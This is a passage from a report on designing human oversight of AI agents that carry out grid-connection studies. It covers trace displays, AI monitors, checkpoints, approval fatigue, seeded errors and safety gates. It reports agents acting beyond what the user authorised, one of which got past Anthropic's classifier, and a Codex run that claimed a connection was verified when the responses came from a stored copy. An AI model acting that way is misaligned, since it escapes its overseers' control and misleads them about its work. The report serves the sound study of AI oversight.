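| EU AI Act, Articles 12–14 and 26 (infrastructure: from 2 December 2027) | Competent, trained people with authority and support | Enough to monitor the system and interpret its output; no list of intermediate results | The provider tests the system and assesses its own compliance |
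| GDPR, Article 22 | For involvement to count, someone with the authority and competence to change the decision | All relevant data | Authorities and courts examine particular cases |
| NERC PER-003 and PER-005 | Certified operators in real-time positions | Not specified | An exam; the employer verifies each task at least once |
| NERC TOP-010 | The operator on duty receives the warnings | The quality of real-time data and analysis; failure of the alarm software | Auditors check that the processes and the alarm monitor exist |
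| NERC FAC-002 | No particular person | Not specified, but the study must cover assumptions and alternatives | Auditors can examine the study |
| NERC CIP-004 | The company authorises access | Not specified | Auditors check how the company manages access |
| New York's order | No particular person | Not specified; utilities report their AI uses and procedures to the regulator | The regulator evaluates the procedures |

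The tests in the last column concern software, qualifications, procedures or single cases. None of them would show whether an engineer catches 30% or 80% of flawed studies. Green proposes that agencies prove their staff can oversee a tool before using it, which would fill this gap, but none of these rules requires this.

Auditors would also miss it if reviewers began to examine less. To notice, they would have to ask what reviewers had opened, and no rule in the table requires a utility to record that.

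Planning engineers have the least protection. Their software probably falls outside Annex III, and they do their work years before the operations that NERC certificates cover. Most of their decisions concern companies, so Article 22 rarely applies. In Texas, a rule requires the study to cover its assumptions, but no rule requires that the engineer who signs the solar farm's report be shown the name of the network model.

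Legislators have a reason to avoid fixed lists of what reviewers must see, because a list that suited connection studies would be useless for a map of conservation areas. A duty to sign off all 30 steps of an agent's work would encourage people to click through them. TOP-010 avoids a fixed list by letting each company choose its own quality criteria, but it requires the company to have some and to show operators the result. A similar rule for planning could require a utility to name in advance the few intermediate results that could change a decision, and to show them to the engineer before approval.

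## How should automated work be presented so that it can be checked?

Reviewers can miss an agent's mistakes even when they have the full record of what it did. They tend to do better when a display directs them to a few points they can check against other information, but some displays also make them more confident in wrong answers. A utility therefore has to decide which intermediate results to show its engineers, when to show them, and what to provide for comparison.

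### Errors in a complete record

An agent's trace is the record of its steps, tool calls and stated reasoning. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check the trace of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that works in a web browser. Magentic-UI's screen lists each action with the reason for it, along with summaries and screenshots.

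In the first of the three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one, and only three participants noticed. In another task, the log recorded that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained two items.

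Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Several focused on the final result, or looked further only if something in the result seemed wrong. An engineer who reviews a connection study this way has no reason to open the trace when the report gives a plausible line loading of 78%.

### Three shorter displays

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three summaries of the trace by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. A citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer, ticked off those the agent had met, and listed the agent's assumptions. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They could still open the full trace.

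| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with its own three questions, which may explain some of the difference. The reasons people gave for accepting wrong answers are more informative. They often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of a connection study would look just as reasonable if the agent had used the wrong year's network model, because the steps and their order would be the same.

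This seems to conflict with the experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which a diagram of the agent's steps helped people judge its work. But that diagram mainly exposed errors in how the work was structured. A summary of the process tends to hide a different kind of error, in which the agent chooses the right step but carries it out badly.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

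The third study tested a new interface that combined the full trace with the requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if something contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if the agent had not found out whether it was met. Clicking a requirement opened the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half with the ordinary trace and half with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong.

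Participants judged 73% of answers correctly with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new interface. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each. The gain came entirely from right answers, two of which they had rejected with the ordinary trace.

When participants found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the ordinary trace. With so few participants, the time saved could be due to chance. The evidence for the rise in misplaced confidence is only slightly stronger.

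The green ticks may partly explain this. If the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a tick, so participants saw the agent's own claim presented as a check. Many participants also checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. In a grid study, the arithmetic is the part least likely to be wrong. A tick beside "correct network model" is useful only if it comes from comparing the solver's input file with the plant's opening date, without relying on the agent's description.

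The comparison may understate the interface's benefit. Participants had a browser and many redid the task, which could have made the results more similar. Few reviewers would make that effort in their daily work.

### Choosing the decisions that need a person

Another approach is to show reviewers only the decisions that matter, each with its evidence. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second AI model, called a monitor, can select these decisions. They built three datasets of 100 cases each from software projects.

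- SpecGAP removes 484 requirements from the documents that describe the software. The monitor has to find rules that the code follows but the document no longer mentions, such as how a test scores unanswered questions.
- SilentSwap contains 500 changes to what programs do, none of which the existing tests detect. One change makes a program accept answers with a similar meaning when it should require an exact match.
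- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something a coding agent had done. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection and has to identify the decision.

Sun and colleagues also developed a way to organise the record before the monitor reads it. A fixed program, with no AI model in it, divides the record into pieces and keeps a pointer from each piece to its source. For a session, it combines what the user asked for, what the agent did and what came back into units, groups the units by task, and links tasks that refer to each other. The monitor reads the organised version and reports a decision, its practical effect, the choice the user should confirm, and one or two pieces of evidence.

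On the real sessions, the eight models that Sun and colleagues tested cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases when they read the raw record. With the organised record, every model improved, and the range was 37% to 61%. The models still had difficulty identifying the decision itself, and none scored above 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers examined the failures of three models, they found that the relevant events had been in view every time, but the models had misjudged them, as people did in the other studies.

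A monitor that flags too much brings back the original problem. In a separate test, half of the sessions contained a decision worth raising. With the organised record, the model GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of those sessions and 16% of the rest. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84%, so its warnings did little to distinguish the two groups. Suppose 10 of every 100 connection studies contained a decision that needed a person. At GLM-5.3's rates, an engineer would get about 5 correct warnings and 14 false ones, and no warning about the other 5 decisions. Such warnings could supplement a fixed list of results that the engineer always sees, but they are too unreliable to replace it.

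Sun and colleagues also added their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran five research tasks once with it and once without. In one task, adding extra training data appeared to raise a model's accuracy from 71.7% to 75%. Without the added review, Codex reported the improvement. With it, Codex found that 8 of the 80 extra samples came from the test data, told the user, and kept the original version. In all five tasks, Codex with the review raised an issue that it had not otherwise asked the user to verify. Because each task was run only once each way, the results can only illustrate the method, and nobody tested whether users then made better decisions.

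### Checkpoints before irreversible steps

A checkpoint is a point where the agent cannot continue without a person's approval. Checkpoints are strongest when the agent also lacks the technical permission to proceed alone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a website where everything the agent produces arrives as a proposed change that software has already checked for correct format. The agent cannot write to the live database or publish a page. The text acknowledges that existing studies of how people rely on AI do not test such arrangements. The case for them rests mostly on the reasoning that a mistake in a proposal does no harm until someone approves it.

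In the test by Zhou and colleagues, pausing for intermediate checks saved the most time when the agent's error came early. The checks cut the total time by about 29% for early errors and about 2% for errors in the middle, but added 4.5% for late ones. An intermediate check also took 38% less time on average than a check at the end, because people had only the latest steps to consider.

A simple rule follows for where to put a checkpoint. Let p be the chance that the work since the last check contains an error, d the chance that the reviewer catches it at this point, L the loss avoided by catching it now, and c the cost of the check, including waiting. The checkpoint is worthwhile if

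p × d × L > c.

Suppose the agent picks the wrong network model in 2% of studies, the engineer would notice in 70% of those cases, and an error found only at the end costs $20,000 in repeated work. Checking the model at the start then saves $280 per study on average and takes perhaps ten minutes of an engineer's time. A check just before the final report would save almost no repeated work. That later check is still justified if the next step is to send the developer a binding offer, because L then includes the harm of acting on a flawed study. Zhou and colleagues count only time in their model, but they suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

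Checking everything is a poor alternative. In the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts had 20 minutes to review an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses.

Reviewers may also want to skip the checks they most need. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, some participants expected an easy task such as online shopping to need few checks, although agents often failed at it. An office should therefore use recorded errors, rather than how difficult a step looks, to decide where to place checkpoints.

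### Assumptions and sources beside the result

An agent often has to make assumptions when its instructions are incomplete. In the aquarium task, it assumed that the family did not live in Washington state, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed, one of them because the agent had asked. If the display lists such assumptions beside the answer, a reviewer can object to them without reading the trace. Participants in the later studies praised these lists, and some used them to find errors. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues never tested the lists separately from the rest of the display, so it is unknown how much the lists alone helped.

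An agent's list of assumptions contains only those it recognises as assumptions. If the agent misreads ERCOT's cutoff rule, it may treat the 2024 network model as a fact and leave it off the list. An office can reduce this risk by requiring certain entries, such as the model year, in every study, whether or not the agent considers them doubtful. The list is also more useful if it shows what would change under the alternative. A reviewer is less likely to overlook "Summer 2024 model" if the entry adds that the worst line loading would rise from 78% to 104% in the 2025 model.

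Links from each claim to its source make checking quicker, especially if they open the two things the reviewer needs to compare. In the study by Wu and colleagues, people who looked at both the output and the agent's steps, but did not compare sources, judged correctly in 4 of 8 sessions. Those who also compared sources judged correctly in 11 of 13. More careful people may have been more likely to compare sources, so the difference could exaggerate the benefit. Still, the interviews suggest why comparing matters, since participants who relied on the final output often checked that the expected files and entries existed, but not that their contents were right.

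Links can also create false trust. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, some participants accepted a wrong answer because the display offered evidence for every criterion, and several did not open all the screenshots. One participant pointed out that citations keep the reviewer following the agent's path. For a connection study, at least one link should therefore lead to something the agent did not produce or select, such as the developer's original application or the metered flow on the line.

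### Several options in place of one

Presenting several options lets the reviewer see the benefits and drawbacks of each, as TenneT's operators do with GridOptions, whereas a reviewer given a single recommendation can only accept or reject it. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 12 articles on automation in safety-critical work, collects questions that a transparent system should answer, including why it did one thing and not another. A list of alternatives directly answers part of that question.

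The evidence that showing people several options helps them catch errors is weak, and one result suggests that it can hurt. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who saw three candidate answers from an AI did worse on the items the AI got wrong than people who saw none. Several answers that share a mistake can look like independent confirmation. If an agent uses the wrong year's grid model to design three sets of reinforcements, comparing them will not reveal the error.

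Options are therefore better suited to decisions about cost and preference than to checking facts, and they should come from different methods where possible. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the agent's own reinforcement packages cost more than twice as much as those from an optimiser. An engineer who saw one of each would have had an obvious reason to question the difference in cost.

### Asking for the reviewer's judgement first

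People who see a recommendation before forming their own view tend to stay close to that recommendation, which psychologists call anchoring. A display can counter this by asking for the reviewer's own answer first, delaying the recommendation, or showing it only on request. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that these designs, called cognitive forcing functions, reduced overreliance on AI significantly more than explanations did.

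The 2021 experiment covered advice on separate decisions, not the work of an agent. Later research is consistent with the idea but does not settle how well it works for long tasks. Results from Shi and colleagues (2026) also favour letting people answer before they see the AI's suggestions. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) adapts forcing functions to writing with AI-generated text, where a person edits and combines material and there may be no single answer to commit to. A connection study involves both kinds of task. An engineer cannot work out the whole study in advance but can state which year's model applies or which line they expect to overload.

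Users tend to dislike these designs. In the 2021 experiment, they gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced overreliance most. A utility that chose software based on its engineers' preferences could therefore end up with the screen that reduces overreliance least. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy demanding thought.

However, people sometimes accept friction. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, 77% of participants disagreed that intermediate checks disrupted their work, and 71% agreed that the checks saved time. People probably accept an interruption more readily when they can see that it spares them rework, whereas being forced to guess mostly feels like extra effort. An office could show engineers how often their first answer differed from the agent's and which was right, so that they can see the benefit of guessing first.

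Asking operators for their own view first also takes time that a control room may not have. If a line is overloading, the operator should see the proposed remedy at once. The evening check of the next day's plan is a better time to ask operators where they expect congestion.

### Actual state and the age of data

A display should show what the equipment or software is doing, not only what someone told it to do. The light at Three Mile Island and the green flags in Wales did not do this. Agents can cause the same problem. In one of the Codex tasks, all four checks of a connection to an outside service passed, and Codex reported that it had verified the connection. But the responses had come from a stored copy, and the software had made no live request.

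A grid study should take the name of the network model from the solver's input file, not from the agent's log. Each result should show when the solver produced it, so that operators don't mistake a stored answer for a new run. Operators also need to know when the original measurement was taken. The screen's last refresh time is no substitute, because a display can redraw an old value every second and appear up to date.

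The evidence for showing data ages comes from accidents and single cases, since none of these experiments compared displays with and without them. A time beside each of several hundred readings could also add clutter that people ignore, so it is probably better to highlight only values older than an agreed limit and show the other times on request.

### A new review for the grid-connection study

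In the earlier example of the Texas solar farm, an agent carries out the connection study. The design below gives the engineer four intermediate results, spread over three pauses, and then the final report. Nobody has tested the whole design, but each part follows from the evidence above.

| When | What the engineer sees | What they compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Before any power flow | Name and year of the network model, read from the solver's input | The opening date in the developer's application, and the engineer's own answer |
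| At the same pause | Demand and generation near the plant, as separate figures | Meter readings and the last approved study of the area |
| After the contingency analysis | Overloads with the plant and without it | Each other, and the outages the engineer expected to matter |
| Before costing and the report | Two or three reinforcement packages, one from an optimiser | Each other, by cost and remaining overloads |

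The engineer checks the network model first because every later result depends on it and none of them would reveal that it was wrong. The screen shows the plant's opening date and the cutoff rule, and the engineer enters the model year before seeing the agent's choice. If the plant is due to open on 1 July 2024, the engineer should enter 2025. If the agent has loaded the 2024 model, the engineer sees the mismatch within minutes, before the agent has built anything on the mistake.

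Demand and generation appear separately because errors in them can cancel out in the line flow, as in the earlier example of the town with one line. Comparing each figure with the meter readings would reveal these errors.

The second pause is for deciding whether the new plant is responsible for an overload, which the solver cannot judge. Running the contingency analysis with and without the plant shows which overloads were already there. Before reading the agent's list, the engineer notes two or three outages that they expect to cause trouble. If one is missing from the list, they can investigate an omission they might otherwise have missed.

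At the third pause, the engineer compares the reinforcement packages before anyone has written a polished report on one of them. Wasteful spending is easiest to see at this stage. Planners may also prefer a more expensive package here for reasons the software does not take into account.

The work does not pause for review after the basic power flow, because the solver calculates it from inputs that the engineer has just checked. It does not pause after the price list either, because an arithmetic error there is easy to correct and the final review covers it. The report presents short-circuit and stability results with a link to each case near its limit. If nobody has compared the plant's computer model with the settings of the real equipment, the report marks that item with a question mark instead of a tick.

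The engineer then approves the report, and only the engineer's account can release the offer to the developer. The agent works on a copy of the network model, so it cannot alter the one other teams use.

The three pauses might take an engineer an hour or two in a process that lasts at least 18 months. Most of the delay would come from waiting for the engineer to be free. The agent can keep working on its copy in the meantime, as long as the screen hides the later results until the engineer has answered. If the engineer rejects an assumption, the office loses only some computing time.

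A change at one pause can also invalidate an earlier approval. If the engineer corrects the assumed generation after seeing the overloads, the software has to rerun every step that depends on it and cancel the approvals of the old results. Otherwise the final report could include a signature approving figures that are no longer in it.

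## How can an organisation keep its reviewers able and attentive?

A person who reviews 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, before any breaks. Two hours of meals, handovers and messages reduce that to 54 seconds. Nobody can check a switching plan properly in 54 seconds, whatever the display, so better screens help only if managers also control the workload.

### How many decisions one person can review

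A manager can work backwards from the time a real check takes. Let A be the minutes available for review in a shift, t the minutes that a routine check takes, q the share of decisions that need a closer look, and r the extra minutes each of those takes. One person can then review

N = A / (t + q × r)

decisions per shift. Suppose that a reviewer has 360 minutes, a routine check takes 6, and one decision in ten needs another 20. The limit is 45 decisions, and reviewing all 400 would take nine people.

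An office could set t by timing how long experienced reviewers need to find most of the errors in cases where the errors are known. It should not use a log of current reviews, because that only records how long people take when they are rushed. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues needed an average of 10.8 minutes to resolve a silent defect. At that rate, the limit would be 33 reviews a shift. If the staged review of the solar farm's study takes 90 minutes, an engineer can do four a day. These are upper limits because work arrives unevenly. For example, a storm can bring a control room ten recommendations in 15 minutes.

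An organisation with too few reviewers can hire more, have the software make fewer recommendations, or review only a sample. The EDPS accepts sampling where volumes are high, but warns that reviewers often see a bad decision only after it has done harm, and may miss errors in the cases outside the sample. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. A planning office can avoid the delay by drawing its sample before it sends any offers. It should also record the remaining cases as unreviewed, because signing all 400 would hide that people checked only 45.

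Production targets can keep even able reviewers from checking decisions properly. Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system called Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. Staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review. The EDPS attributes this partly to targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

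### Approval fatigue

The most detailed data on routine approval come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In its original default mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

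A high approval rate for commands does not prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless. However, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Plans come up less often than permission prompts and cover more of the work, which may make them easier to take seriously. Users may also reject plans as a matter of taste, so the difference between the two rates is not a direct measure of vigilance.

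Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share was low even early in a session, at about 17%, and was about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with its own software, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline.

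Experienced users approve fewer steps individually. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic analysis in which new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from approving each step (in the loop) to stepping in when something goes wrong (on the loop). This approach can work for code that a programmer can restore to an earlier version, but it is riskier for a switching action that may cut off a town.

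Some people also get rid of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had a standing rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A utility that asks its engineers for too many approvals should expect them to look for similar shortcuts.

### Saving attention for the steps that matter

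Risk-based approval lets harmless steps run without review and requires approval only where an error could do real damage. Anthropic describes a version with three tiers. Actions that only read information go ahead. Changes to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can inspect and undo them later. A second AI model judges everything else and blocks what looks dangerous or unauthorised. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

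In the solar farm's study, this would let the agent work on its own copy of the network model but not release the offer.

The second model still allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. It did much better than people on the commands from the tester experiment, blocking 89% of them. That is a good reason not to spend human attention on routine permissions, but Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

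These tiers leave a larger gap for planning work because they rank an action by the damage it can do directly. Opening the wrong year's network model only reads a file, so it would pass through the first tier unseen, yet it can make the whole study wrong. An office therefore also has to add a checkpoint to any step that could change the final decision, even if the step is easy to undo.

### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

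A seeded error is a known mistake placed in the work to test whether the reviewer catches it. Many airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners get feedback on whether they found it, and the system records their hit rate. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that at many airports, under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

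At one European airport, screeners found 88% of the inserted threats on average. But some of the images were easy to recognise as fakes. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray but only 8% for bags. Screeners may therefore learn to recognise the fake images rather than the threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate for baggage screeners as high as 95%. That figure comes from a different test, so the two results are not directly comparable, but a good score on inserted images doesn't guarantee good detection.

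Seeded errors may also help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. Adding 50 probe trials with feedback to 250 ordinary trials raised the share of targets that people found in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed rare. This worked equally well whether the probe trials came in one block or were scattered through the session. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared in the probe trials. Eye tracking suggested that people looked more for the features they had been tested on, rather than searching more of the display.

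If this carries over, an office that seeds only unit errors will train its engineers to find unit errors. It should base its seeds on real mistakes and vary them, so that they include both the wrong grid year and a missing outage.

Other results are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. In seven earlier experiments on rare targets, the only remedy that helped was a burst of frequent targets with feedback, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that it also increased false alarms. The case for using inserted test cases to measure reviewers' performance is therefore stronger than the case for using them to improve it.

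Feedback also needs care. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which feedback on every case made people more reluctant to report a rare target, because nearly all of it confirmed that there was nothing to find. An office should tell engineers promptly about the seeded errors they missed, but confirming every correct approval could do harm.

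Seeding also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors slip through. If reviewers catch a share f of the seeded errors and find k real ones, they have probably missed about

k(1 − f) / f

real errors. A team that catches 70% of its seeds and finds 14 real errors in a quarter has probably missed about six. This assumes that the seeds are as hard to find as real errors. If they are easier, the team has missed more. The numbers are also too small to judge individuals. An engineer who catches 14 of 20 seeds could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

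A seeded error must never reach a developer or the live grid. The software should keep a separate list of seeded studies and block their release, whatever the reviewer decides. In a control room, a false reading on a live display could lead an operator to switch real equipment, so seeded errors should be placed in the simulator or in a practice copy of the next day's plan. During a shift, supervisors could ask operators short questions about the state of the system, which the EDPS suggests as another way to keep them engaged.

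### What review times and override rates can show

Reviewers encounter seeded errors only occasionally, but a computer system can log every review. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, reviewers who disagree with the agent less and less, and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Each trend can also have a harmless cause.

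| If this falls | Worrying explanation | Harmless explanation | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per review | Reviewers examine less | They know the work better, or the display has improved | Leave the report open while doing something else |
| Override rate | Reviewers defer to the agent | The agent makes fewer mistakes | Reject a few trivial items |
| Intermediate results opened | Reviewers no longer look for evidence | The first page already shows what they need | Click through every page |

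An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that this may reflect trust in the tool but says it also raises questions about how independently the officers judge risk. The rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Review time is more informative when an office compares it with the difficulty of the work. If all reviews have become quicker, the agent may have improved, but that would not explain why engineers spend as long on a study with 8 steps as on one with 30. If the engineers also catch a smaller share of seeded errors over the same period, harmless explanations become much less likely.

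Logs of operators' behaviour carry some information about their mistakes. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to handle alarms in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Using logged measures such as reaction times and alarms acknowledged, their model classified 89.5% of outcomes correctly and identified 78% of the errors, but a model that always predicted success would have been right about 72% of the time. Some of the inputs, such as the plant's recovery time, also become available only when the episode is nearly over. The result supports using logs to decide which episodes to examine, but not to judge an operator.

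The logs are also a form of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers may reuse them to evaluate performance, and that people work towards any measure that becomes a target. An engineer whose pay depends on review time, for example, will produce long review times. An office can reduce both problems by reporting results for teams, deleting individual records after a fixed period, and agreeing the permitted uses with staff beforehand. Airports instead attach consequences to individual scores, which is easier to defend for a screener who sees hundreds of test images than for an engineer who sees 20.

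### Training, practice and breaks

Nuclear operators have some of the strictest rules for keeping skills current. In the United States, licensed operators go through a requalification programme that repeats at least every two years. It includes a comprehensive written exam and an annual operating test, much of it in a simulator. Grid operators in North America renew their NERC certificates every three years by completing training hours, some of them in simulations.

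Training helps only if the exercises include the right failures. The simulator used to train Three Mile Island's operators could not show the water level in the pressuriser rising while the pressure fell, the combination that misled them in 1979. Exercises for people who oversee an agent should include studies in which the agent is wrong but its report looks normal. The EDPS cites research showing that direct experience of a system's failures during training can reduce automation bias. Such experience is more promising than a general warning about the bias.

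Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. Practice should concentrate on judgement, which was the weak point of the airline pilots studied by Casner and colleagues. For one study in every 20, an engineer could choose the network model, predict the worst outages and sketch the reinforcements before seeing any of the agent's work. The usual solver would still do the calculations. Comparing the engineer's work with the agent's would also test the agent. It is unclear how much practice is enough, because the research on pilots and endoscopists measured lost skill but did not test a remedy.

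The evidence on breaks is better. EU rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray review. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, point out that this limit is a precaution without clear evidence behind it. They had screeners do an hour of simulated screening, either without stopping or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and found no drop in performance in either group. Screeners who worked without breaks felt more distress, but Sterchi (2023), in *Should Security Officers Be Limited to 20 Minutes of X-Ray Image Screening?*, describes the difference as small.

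The participants were professionals actively searching images in a simulation where threats were far more common than at a real checkpoint, so the result may not apply to someone who approves nearly identical prompts all afternoon. Breaks are still worthwhile for the staff's sake, but a manager should not expect them to make up for an impossible workload.

Rotation has less direct evidence. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The second probably suits grid planning better, because an engineer who keeps changing regions may never learn any region's normal voltages.

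### Independence and the power to refuse

A reviewer should not gain from an approval. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating the people who approve from the people who benefit, so the engineer who approves the solar farm's study should not report to the manager whose bonus depends on how many plants connect that year. Separation may not be enough if everyone knows what the organisation wants. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow an AI system designed to be fair than an unfair one. They tended to put the company's interests first even when nobody had spelled those interests out.

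A second reviewer can help, but usually less than managers expect. If two engineers each catch 70% of flawed studies independently, only 9% get past both. But if the second relaxes after seeing the first one's signature and catches just 20% of what the first missed, 24% get through, which is only slightly better than the 30% that would get past one engineer. Even a second engineer who stays attentive may miss the same difficult errors as the first.

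Experiments on adding a second reviewer have had mixed results. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people search reduced misses of rare targets and another in which it did not. Pairs in Skitka's experiment made as many errors as people working alone. The EDPS distinguishes reviews in sequence, where the second person checks the first one's decision, from parallel reviews, where neither knows what the other decided. Parallel review prevents the first opinion from influencing the second and lets the office measure how often the two disagree. It also takes twice as much time, so an office might use it only for the largest projects and a random sample of the rest.

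Reviewers also need to be able to stop the work without being punished for it. After the 2003 blackout, the US-Canadian task force recommended protecting operators from liability or retaliation if they cut off customers under approved guidelines. A planning office could similarly protect anyone who refuses a study in good faith, even if the study turns out to be sound. Managers who overrule a refusal should have to sign the decision themselves and give a reason. Rejecting a study should take no more paperwork than approving one, since extra effort discourages people from correcting the software.

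### What to report each quarter

Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct single outputs from people who watch for patterns over many decisions. An infrastructure operator needs someone in the second role, and that person needs figures that an approval log does not provide. The table shows invented figures for a team that reviews connection studies, covering two quarters.

| Measure | First quarter | Second quarter |
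|---|---|---|
| Studies approved | 120 | 180 |
| Reviewer hours available per study | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Median review time | 95 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Reviews in which the engineer opened every required intermediate result | 96% | 71% |
| Studies sent back for correction | 8% | 5% |
| Seeded errors caught | 21 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Reviewers up to date with unassisted practice | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Refusals overruled by a manager | 0 of 10 | 3 of 9 |

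An approval log would show only that output had risen by half. The other rows suggest that the same staff took on more studies, examined each one less and lost some of their authority to refuse. Chance could explain part of the fall in seeded errors caught, but it would not easily explain all these changes together. The manager should first reduce the number of studies per engineer, because the engineers have too little time and retraining would not give them more.

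## Can software check the steps that people no longer see?

Giving each engineer fewer studies costs money, and some of their checks don't need a person. Software can block actions that would break a fixed limit, rerun a study to confirm it was the right one, or pass an agent's work to a second AI model for review. Fatigue doesn't affect these checks, and they catch some errors that people often miss. Their main weakness is that they may depend on the same wrong assumption as the agent.

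### Limits that apply to any action

A protection relay disconnects a faulty line whatever caused the fault. Engineers can limit an agent in the same way, by checking the actions it proposes without examining its reasons. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the AI Act's oversight measures include, where relevant, built-in constraints that the system cannot override. They also cite a technical report from ISO, the international standards body, on using safety functions that contain no AI to keep AI-controlled equipment safe.

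The simplest limit is a permitted range, such as a maximum output for a generator. But a range can't catch an action that is harmful only in the present state of the grid. Opening a line, for example, is a routine command that may overload the line next to it. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a gate for such cases. The gate checks that the command is on a short list and has valid values, then runs a simplified power flow on a copy of the network model to predict the result. It releases the command only if the network stays connected, lines and generators stay within their limits, and any cut to customers' supply stays within a set amount. Otherwise it blocks the command and sends an operator a list of the limits it would have broken.

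Rafy tested the gate on a 14-node network, using a random command generator in place of an AI agent. In 500 trials, the generator proposed 421 unsafe actions. The gate stopped all of them, while a check of the commands' format stopped none. However, the gate used the same network model that had defined which actions were unsafe, so the perfect score shows only that the gate follows its own rules, as Rafy acknowledges. When the lines could carry 20% less than the model assumed, the gate approved 30% of the unsafe actions.

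An action can also stay within every limit and still be a poor choice, as with the overpriced reinforcement packages in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

A planning office can write its own limits. For the solar farm, a short program could compare the plant's opening date with the year of the network model in the solver's input, and block the study if they don't match. It would catch the wrong-year error every time, but only if someone had anticipated that error and written the rule correctly. If the programmer wrote "after 1 July" instead of "on or after 1 July", a plant due to open on 1 July would pass with the wrong model.

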